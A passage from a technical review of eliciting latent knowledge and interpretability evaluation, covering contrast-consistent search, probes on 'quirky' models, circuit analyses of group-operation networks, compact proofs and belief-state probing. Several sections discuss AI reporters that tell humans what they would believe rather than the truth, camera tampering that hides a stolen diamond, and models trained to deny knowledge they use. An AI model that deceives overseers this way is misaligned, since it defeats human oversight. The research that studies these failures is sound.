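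Another group of proposals used a series of increasingly complicated predictors and penalized only the change from each reporter to the next. The first reporter might well be a translator, and small updates could keep the later ones honest. The Alignment Research Center objected that a predictor might add a new way of predicting, as when someone who has tracked cells in the Game of Life starts to track gliders. A translator for the new part could be longer than a simulator, so the reporter might become a mixture of the two.

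Nearly all these counterexamples assume that simulation is much simpler and faster than translation. The competition therefore provides more evidence about what could go wrong in that case than about how often it arises.

### What the predictor knows

All of this assumes that the predictor knows the diamond is gone. Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of knowledge, but an appendix lists conditions that together would make a convincing case that an AI knows something. The question must be about something definite in the world, with effects that people roughly understand. The AI must be able to predict how people talk about it. Some feature of the AI's computation must also track the fact reliably and improve the AI's predictions by doing so, including on the input in question, so a successful probe isn't enough on its own.

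How complex a translator can be depends on how we define what a predictor knows. Christiano and colleagues think the worst cases are those where the translation is more complex than the predictor, but researchers disagree about whether such cases exist. If a predictor knows only what it uses to improve its predictions, a translator should need little more than the relevant parts of the predictor and a description of the human model. The translator could then be very large, but not compared with the predictor.

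However, a predictor might represent the positions of the diamond and the vault's walls without ever calculating whether the diamond is inside the vault. The translator would have to do that calculation, and other questions could require far more computation. The definition can also exclude too much. Once a perfect picture covers the camera, what happens to the diamond may no longer affect the recording. Tracking the diamond would then not improve the predictions, and the predictor wouldn't count as knowing that the diamond was gone.

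The limit therefore seems plausible for answers that the predictor already calculates, and doubtful for the rest. Even if it held for all answers, it wouldn't make the complexity penalty reliable. A translator of 1,600,000 bits could be much smaller than its predictor, and the penalty would still favor a simulator of 1,000,000 bits.

### Searching for truth without labels

Since human labels favor the simulator, we might try to do without them. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which looks for a direction in a language model's activations that behaves as truth should. It turns each question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It records the activations for both, then subtracts the average for all the "Yes" texts from one and the average for all the "No" texts from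 the other, so that the last word doesn't dominate. A linear probe then gives each text a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No", and training minimises

loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

*Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (2023) explains the two terms. The first is zero when the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1, as they should. The second discourages the probe from answering 0.5 to everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

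Truth isn't the only thing with these properties. Choose any yes-or-no property of a question, and let h be 1 if the question has it and 0 if not. If the probe sets p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h, the loss is exactly zero. "The question mentions a cat" therefore does as well as "the answer is yes", provided the probe can read it. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) makes this argument and shows that it matters in practice. When a character's opinion was added to the texts, the probe could pick out the opinion instead of the right answer, which is uncomfortably close to finding a human simulator. The paper also suggests that the paired texts account for much of what the probe finds, and that the consistency term may not matter much.

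The feature CCS finds therefore depends on which one is most prominent in the activations. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) says that CCS implicitly assumes this feature is knowledge. The paper's method groups similar activations and adjusts each group separately, which removes some distracting features. It doesn't solve the harder problem of separating what a model knows from what it represents someone else as knowing.

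### Models trained to answer wrongly

In later experiments, Alex Mallen and Nora Belrose created a gap between language models' latent knowledge and their output by training "quirky" models to make systematic mistakes when a particular name appeared in the prompt. *Split Personality Training* (2026) cites this work as showing that linear probes can recover the correct answers from a model's activations even when its output is wrong. Mallen and Belrose measured how well a probe separated true statements from false ones. By this measure, their best probe closed 89% of the gap between prompts that produced wrong answers and prompts that produced right ones, and 75% on harder questions than it was trained on.

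The result on harder questions is encouraging because it tests whether a simple reporter trained on easy cases remains truthful. But a linear probe worked here, so the translation was simple, and the counterexamples concern cases where it isn't. The researchers also knew all the answers, so a probe for "what a well-informed person would say" could have done just as well.

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three families of models to use a fact while denying that they knew it. One model, for example, wrote replies that suited a female user but denied knowing the user's gender. In the techniques that worked best in every setting, the researchers wrote the beginning of a reply and let the model finish it, which revealed the secret without looking inside the model. This is useful for auditing, but it relies on the model already being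 able to put its knowledge into words.

Researchers in 2026 have tried both internal and external reporters. *Split Personality Training* trains a second personality inside the model to reveal what the first one knows, instead of training a separate network to read the activations. *MechELK* tests its method on several benchmarks, including 1,200 factual questions with quirky models. It measures how often the method finds the right answer and how often it wrongly reports hidden knowledge. Both measures are necessary because a flexible reporter can supply knowledge that the model never had.

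### A translation that nobody has to find

In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) want to learn what a person values from the person's ratings of an AI, even when the person misunderstands what the AI did. They describe the person's ontology as a list of features, each present to some degree in any course of events, and the person's values as weights on those features.

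In one of their examples, an evaluator rates computer code and misses a security flaw. Suppose the evaluator values working code at 2 and a security flaw at −5 (the weights are invented here). Working code with an unnoticed flaw gets a 2. If we assume that the evaluator saw the flaw, we will conclude that flaws don't matter to the evaluator. If we know that the evaluator missed it, we will conclude only that we can't learn the value of a flaw from this rating. We then need a rating of working code with a flaw that the evaluator notices. That code gets a −3, and we can work out the −5 by comparing the two ratings.

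In practice nobody has a list of the evaluator's features, so Lang and Forré propose using a capable network's activations instead. This requires a linear ontology translation, a linear map Ψ from the network's features to the person's such that

Ψ(λ′(x)) = λ(x) and Ψ(ε′(o)) = ε(o)

Here λ(x) lists how strongly each human feature is really present in the course of events x, and ε(o) lists what the person believes after seeing observation o. The symbols λ′ and ε′ are their counterparts in the network's features. The first equation defines the translation, and the second makes it compatible with the person's beliefs.

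They prove that if such a map exists, the network's features can express both the person's true values and the person's ratings. If the ratings also cover enough different cases, any weights on the network's features that reproduce the ratings will give the correct value for every course of events. The map only has to exist, so nobody has to choose between a translator and a simulator by asking which is simpler. They cite sparse autoencoders, which map activations to readable features in a roughly similar way, as evidence that the map might exist.

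The difficulty is then in obtaining ε′, which has to miss whatever the person would miss. Lang and Forré suggest prompting the network to think like a typical evaluator, or using a version from earlier in its training, and call this the most speculative part of their proposal. In effect, they need a human simulator to interpret the ratings, but they keep it separate from the network's account of what happened. The theory also requires the translation to be linear and exact. They give reasons to hope for this, but no experiments that test it.

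### Asking why the answers agree

Christiano and colleagues were most excited about examining why a reporter's answers are consistent. People expect a diamond that is in the vault after 10 minutes to be there after 11. If the predictor had a neuron for each of these facts and a strong connection between them, the translator's answers would agree because of that connection. The simulator's answers agree because it looks for a story that would make sense to a person. If we searched for a reporter together with the simplest explanation of its consistency, we might favor the translator even when it was longer than the simulator, because its consistency would have a short explanation in terms of the predictor.

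This applies simplicity to the mechanism behind the answers rather than to the reporter that produces them. In 2021 nobody could say exactly what a "reason" was. The Alignment Research Center later worked on that question by trying to formalise heuristic arguments, which explain a network's behavior from its structure without proving it. One intended use was to explain why the predictor normally predicts a visible diamond, then flag any case where it does so for a different reason. That could expose tampering without translating the predictor's concepts. By 2025 the center was working on the more basic task of estimating a network's average output from its weights, at least as accurately as running it on random inputs would with the same amount of computation.

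## Testing the criteria on networks whose computation is known

An explanation of why a network's answers agree is useful only if it is correct, and for a large model nobody has the correct explanation to check it against. Barez and colleagues report recent calls for claims in the field to be falsifiable and reproducible. Claims about small networks are easier to test, because researchers can build in a mechanism themselves or choose a task whose mathematics they fully understand.

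### What could count as evidence

Four kinds of evidence could support the claim that a decomposition is the network's own.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A method recovers a mechanism that somebody planted | The method works on networks built that way | Trained networks may be built differently |
| An explanation correctly predicts new interventions | The parts behave as described in those tests | Rival explanations that predict the same results |
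| An explanation correctly predicts outputs on new inputs | It covers more than the examples behind it | Any other mechanism with the same outputs |
| An explanation leads to a short proof that the network performs well | It accounts for performance on every input the proof covers | True explanations that nobody can yet turn into a proof |

A planted mechanism can reveal failures that are not visible in ordinary scores. For example, Korznikov and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders could reconstruct artificial activations fairly well while missing most of the directions used to generate them.

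### Networks built from programs

In 2023, David Lindner and colleagues at DeepMind released Tracr, a compiler that turns short programs into the weights of a transformer. The programs are in RASP, a small language based on operations that a transformer can carry out. Whoever writes the program knows every variable in the resulting network and where to find it.

This is a clean test, but an easy one for methods that favor sparsity, because Tracr gives each variable its own directions and leaves most weights at zero, which ordinary training rarely does. Lindner and colleagues therefore also compressed some of their networks, so that variables had to share dimensions.

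Rohan Gupta and colleagues addressed the same problem in 2024 with InterpBench, a set of transformers trained to follow known programs. During training, they swapped internal values and penalized the network if its output didn't change as it would in the program, or if parts outside the intended circuit affected the output. The resulting weights are more like those of an ordinary network, but researchers can still test circuit-finding methods against a known answer.

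The known answer needn't be the smallest circuit, however. If we tested a search for the smallest circuit on the four-neuron XOR network, it would return only one of the two redundant pairs of neurons, while on the two-neuron version it would return both neurons. A method's score can therefore depend on how much redundancy the test programs contain. People seldom write a program that computes the same thing twice, but trained networks often compute one answer in several ways, so a preference for small circuits may do better on compiled programs than on trained networks.

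Building a known program into a network guarantees only that one description of the network is right. Other descriptions may also fit, as Méloux and colleagues found when they enumerated the circuits of XOR networks.

### Two explanations of one network

Another way to get close to a known answer is to train a network on a task that mathematicians understand completely, such as combining the operations in a group. A group is a set of operations that we can combine and undo, for example the 120 ways to rearrange five objects. In the best-studied case, a network with one hidden layer receives two of these rearrangements and must output the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing one after the other.

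Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, explained these networks using representations. In this branch of mathematics, a representation replaces each operation with a matrix, so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining two operations. On a clock, for instance, adding five hours rotates the hand by 150 degrees. Their proposed algorithm has three steps:

1. Convert the inputs a and b into matrices.
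2. Multiply the matrices to get the matrix for the combined operation.
3. Score each possible answer c by undoing it and adding up the diagonal of the matrix that remains.

The score for c is highest when turning the hand back c hours returns it to twelve. If we start at nine o'clock and add five hours, the hand is at 60 degrees. The score for c o'clock is then 2 cos(60° − 30°c), which is 2 for two o'clock and at most 1.73 for any other hour.

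The main network used two representations of the rearrangements, a "sign" representation with one number per rearrangement and a "standard" one with a 4 × 4 matrix for each. Together these explained 84.8% of the variance in the network's outputs and nearly all of the variance in its input weights. Removing the part of the hidden activations that matched the product of the standard matrices raised the loss from 0.0000024 to 7.55. Removing the parts that matched a or b alone made no difference.

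Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained the same kind of network on the same task and came to a different conclusion. They found neurons that each check one fact about where an object goes. Imagine five numbered places with an object in each. One neuron tests whether the combined rearrangement moves the object in place 5 to place 1, using these numbers:

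| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first rearrangement moves the object from place 5 to here | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| The second rearrangement moves the object from here to place 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

The neuron adds one number from each row. The total is zero only if both numbers come from the same column, in which case the object goes from place 5 to place 1. A positive total makes the neuron fire, which rules out every answer that moves the object from place 5 to place 1. Negative totals are cut off at zero, so the network needs another neuron with the signs reversed to detect them. Checking all 25 pairs of places identifies the rearrangement.

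The 24 rearrangements that move the object in place 5 to a given destination form a coset, and this neuron responds the same way to all of them. Across 128 networks trained on five objects and 100 trained on six, over 99.2% of the neurons varied less within the cosets of some subgroup than overall, and most hardly varied within them. Removing the remaining neurons left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 five-object networks.

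Stander and colleagues found no sign that the networks multiplied matrices, except for the single numbers in the sign representation. They explained that the earlier evidence had looked good because a quantity that is constant on cosets is automatically a combination of certain representations, so those representations appear in the weights whether or not the network multiplies their matrices. Neurons that shared a coset also had similar effects on the output, with an average correlation of 0.81. The correlation was about zero for neurons that used different but closely related subgroups, even though they often shared a representation.

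Both teams could inspect every input and weight, could use well-developed mathematics, and had run ablations. To decide between their explanations, researchers needed a test showing how much each one left out.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proposed such a test in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They turn an explanation into a program called a verifier, which calculates a guaranteed minimum for the network's accuracy. The verifier uses the worst case for anything the explanation leaves out, much as adversarial ablation does. The guarantee therefore holds even if the explanation is false, though it is then usually weak.

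The score measures the length of the proof, approximated by the number of arithmetic operations, and how close the guaranteed accuracy is to the true accuracy. We need both measures because an empty proof is as short as possible but guarantees only 0% accuracy, while running the network on every input gives the exact accuracy without explaining anything.

The test used 151 small transformers that read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. These networks attend about 3.4 times as much to each number as to the number one smaller, then copy what they attend to. The table gives averages over all 151.

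| What the proof uses | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: it runs all 16.8 million inputs | 99.9% | 2⁴⁷ |
| The network's separate paths | 95.3% | 2²⁵ |
| The paths and the attention pattern | 70.2% | 2²¹ |
| The same, without using which parts hardly vary | 34.9% | 2²¹ |

Knowing that the output is a sum of separate paths makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the guarantee by less than five percentage points. The proofs in the last two rows are about equally long, but the one that uses more knowledge of the network gives twice the guarantee. Gross and colleagues also compared networks using proofs that treat attention as a single simple pattern. Networks that were closer to having only that pattern got better guarantees, even when the proofs were the same length.

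*Evaluating Explanations* recommends the method because it directly rewards both accuracy and simplicity. The method also makes it harder to hide computation in an alignment map, which assigns meanings to the activations. The verifier has to work through the map, so a complicated map makes the proof longer. But the measure depends on which operations we choose to count, and a cleverer mathematician may find a shorter proof from the same explanation.

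Small errors that follow no pattern are a more serious difficulty. In these networks, it is hard to guarantee that ignoring the weaker attention patterns is safe, even though the main one is about 620 times as strong as the next, because the main pattern comes from multiplying several matrices. When Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst possible way, they overestimated the total error so much that the guarantee became worthless. Ten steps that could each increase an error by 50% would allow it to grow almost 58-fold, even if the errors nearly cancel in practice. A correct explanation of a deep network might therefore fail this test. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of what typically happens, as the Alignment Research Center's heuristic arguments also aim to do.

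### Proofs for the group networks

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) applied this test to the dispute over rearrangements and found that both earlier explanations correctly described individual neurons. The standard representation contains five evenly spaced vectors in four-dimensional space, one for each place, and rearranging the objects rearranges the vectors in the same way. If we measure how far each vector points in a chosen direction, we get five numbers, like those in the neuron's table. The neuron's inputs therefore come from a representation and are also constant on cosets.

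Both teams had missed how the neurons work together. In a complete circuit, all 25 pairs use the same direction, and so the same five numbers, which is why the circuit gives the right answer. The first rearrangement puts each object in some place k. A candidate answer assigns the object a final place, which the second rearrangement fills from some place j. If j and k differ for any object, the candidate is wrong. For each object, the circuit takes the number for j minus the number for k and, if the result is positive, subtracts it from the candidate's score.

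The correct answer loses no points, because j always equals k. For a wrong answer, the five values of j are the same places as the values of k in a different order, so the differences add up to zero. If the five numbers are all different, some of these differences aren't zero, so at least one is positive and the wrong answer loses points.

The margin in favour of the correct answer is also the same for every pair of inputs. A verifier can therefore check an idealised version of the network on one pair instead of all 14,400, then calculate how far the real network could differ from it. Wu and colleagues did this for 100 networks.

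| Explanation | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None: run every input | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Cosets | 0% | not reported |
| Shared vectors and direction | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |

The average of 50.4% combines two groups of networks with very different guarantees. In 55 of the networks, Wu and colleagues found no departure from their explanation, and the guarantee averaged 91.7%. The guarantee for the other 45 was close to zero. In those networks, the neurons didn't share a direction or some of the 25 pairs were missing.

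The coset explanation could still be true despite its 0%. Wu and colleagues say it contains real observations, and that their verifier may have been more pessimistic than necessary. But the explanation doesn't specify which numbers the neurons use, so the verifier has to allow for bad choices. The representation account similarly leaves out how the neurons carry out the multiplication. All 100 networks, including the 45 that Wu and colleagues couldn't explain, fitted both earlier descriptions.

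They also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on networks that add numbers modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, this group has no smaller groups inside it except the trivial one, so the original coset explanation can't apply. Every intervention nevertheless had the same kind of effect as before. One of them replaced each neuron's cut-off at zero with the absolute value. Stander and colleagues had regarded the resulting fall in loss as evidence for cosets, since the representation account didn't predict it. In the networks for addition, the loss also fell, from 0.071 to 0.0045. The reason is that

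max(0, x) = (x + |x|)/2

and the x/2 terms cancel across the neurons, so the change roughly doubles the useful signal. An intervention supports an explanation only to the extent that its rivals predict a different result.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) later extended the idea of cosets to modular addition. On a clock, the hours with the same remainder after division by 3 form a coset, and the remainders for 3 and 4 together identify the hour. Addition modulo 53 has no such cosets because 53 is prime. But a neuron whose response follows a wave responds similarly to numbers at similar points on the wave, and these numbers form an approximate coset. With this looser definition, one description covers both kinds of network. The description is less specific about each, so a verifier would probably need more detail to prove anything useful.

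### Which solution training selects

The same networks show how hard it is to predict which representations will be simple for a network to learn. Chughtai and colleagues expected representations with smaller matrices to be learned more often, but many of the 50 networks they trained from different random seeds learned 5 × 5 representations. The networks also learned the standard 4 × 4 representation much more often than the sign-standard representation, which is the same size.

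Wu and colleagues counted neurons instead. A complete circuit needs one neuron for each pair of vectors, and the smallest suitable set has 5 vectors for the standard representation and 10 for the sign-standard.

| Representation | Matrix size | Smallest set of vectors | Neurons needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4 × 4 | 5 | 25 |
| One of the larger ones | 5 × 5 | 6 | 36 |
| Sign-standard | 4 × 4 | 10 | 100 |

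The order of these set sizes matches how often the networks learned each representation. So simplicity seems to predict what training selects here, but only if we use a measure that nobody had proposed in advance. We also couldn't have counted the neurons without first knowing how the circuit works.

Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, invites mathematicians to study, among other questions, which algorithm training selects from the many that fit the data. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, answer part of this question for a simplified network that squares its neurons' inputs and sees every possible pair during training. They prove that each neuron almost certainly settles on a single representation (together with its mirror image, if it has a separate one). The matrices that describe the neuron's weights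 also become rank-one, as Wu and colleagues had observed. The theorem supports only part of Wu and colleagues' explanation, because it doesn't establish the finite sets of vectors.

For groups in which the order of operations doesn't matter, such as addition, He and colleagues prove that a neuron is equally likely to settle on any representation except the trivial one. The neuron settles on whichever representation is strongest in the random starting weights. In this setting, a preference for simple representations plays no part.

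### Predicting a process with three states

We may not know what a network represents even when we know exactly what process generated its data. Suppose a hidden process has three states, A, B and C. At each step it stays in the same state 90% of the time, and otherwise moves to one of the others at random. It then emits the letter of its current state 85% of the time, and one of the other two letters the rest of the time.

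This description is short, but somebody who sees only the letters can't know the current state. The best they can do is to keep track of its probabilities:

| Letters seen | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| A | 85.0% | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| A, then A | 97.5% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| A, then B | 35.5% | 59.3% | 5.2% |

Because the probabilities add up to 1, we can draw each row as a point in a triangle. Different sequences of letters lead to different points, so a process with three states can require an unlimited number of beliefs.

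*Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) tested whether a transformer represents these beliefs. For a three-state process called Mess3, the theory predicts the points form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales. The researchers trained a transformer to predict the process's output and recorded its activations for every input. They found a linear map from the activations to the triangle, and the resulting points closely matched the predicted fractal.

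The simplest description of the data has one variable with three values. A network that receives only letters can't have that variable, and it seems to have learned an observer's probabilities for those values instead. Choosing the simplest description of the data would therefore lead us to attribute the wrong ontology to the network.

A possible objection is that any good predictor has to contain these beliefs in some form. In our example, the probability that the next letter is A is about 0.11 + 0.66 × (belief in A), so the beliefs and the predictions are almost the same thing. The result still goes beyond this, because a transformer's outputs are on a logarithmic scale and its activations don't have to be related to the probabilities by a linear map. The paper also reports that the inferred beliefs contain information about the whole future, not just the next symbol. But the linear map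 alone doesn't show that the network uses these beliefs to make its predictions.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) give a more familiar example of the difference between the source of the data and the predictor. They simulated planets moving around suns under Newton's laws and trained a transformer to predict their positions. It predicted orbits accurately, even in solar systems it hadn't seen. Newton's laws are a very short description of this data, but neither that nor the accurate predictions shows that the network had learned them.

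To test this, Vafa and colleagues looked at how the network adapted to new tasks. Their method, the inductive bias probe, trains it further on a small set of examples and then examines how it generalises. Suppose the world has a limited number of states, and we give each state a random label of 0 or 1. A network that thinks in terms of those states should give the same label to inputs that share a state, and should often give different labels to inputs that don't. The probe measures both:

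- **Respecting state:** the share of same-state pairs that get the same prediction
- **Distinguishing state:** the share of different-state pairs that get different predictions

A network that always answers 1 scores perfectly on the first measure and zero on the second. For orbits, where the states vary continuously, Vafa and colleagues compared the network with an ideal learner given the planets' relative positions, relative velocities and masses. The network's generalisations matched the ideal learner's poorly.

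Vafa and colleagues also trained the network to predict the gravitational force on a planet. Its predictions were poor, and the formula they found to describe those predictions looked nothing like Newton's law. The formula also changed depending on which solar systems they sampled. They conclude that the network had learned rules of thumb for particular tasks.

The original task may not have required the concept of force. The simulation left out the planets' pull on one another, so each planet followed a regular path around its sun. Johannes Kepler described such paths geometrically, as ellipses, decades before Newton explained them. A network could therefore predict every orbit in the training data without representing force. Newton's laws were the simplest account of how the data arose, but the network only had to predict the right positions.

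The probe is limited because it measures what a network does after further training, which changes the weights. A network might represent a variable and still fail to use it when learning a new task from a few examples. Vafa and colleagues chose this kind of test partly because an ordinary probe can't tell which of several readable descriptions the network uses. But their probe gives the same result whether we describe an Othello board using "black" and "white" or "mine" and "theirs", because it depends only on whether two boards are the same.

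For Othello, Vafa and colleagues found that models generalised more according to which moves were legal next than according to the board itself. This can be consistent with the evidence that Othello-GPT represents the board and uses it, because a network could use the board to work out the legal moves and then rely mostly on the legal moves when it learns something new. Which variables we find may therefore depend on whether we study the original task or the way the network adapts. The difference matters in practice, since models that did better on the inductive bias probe also did better when trained on new tasks that depended on the state of the world.
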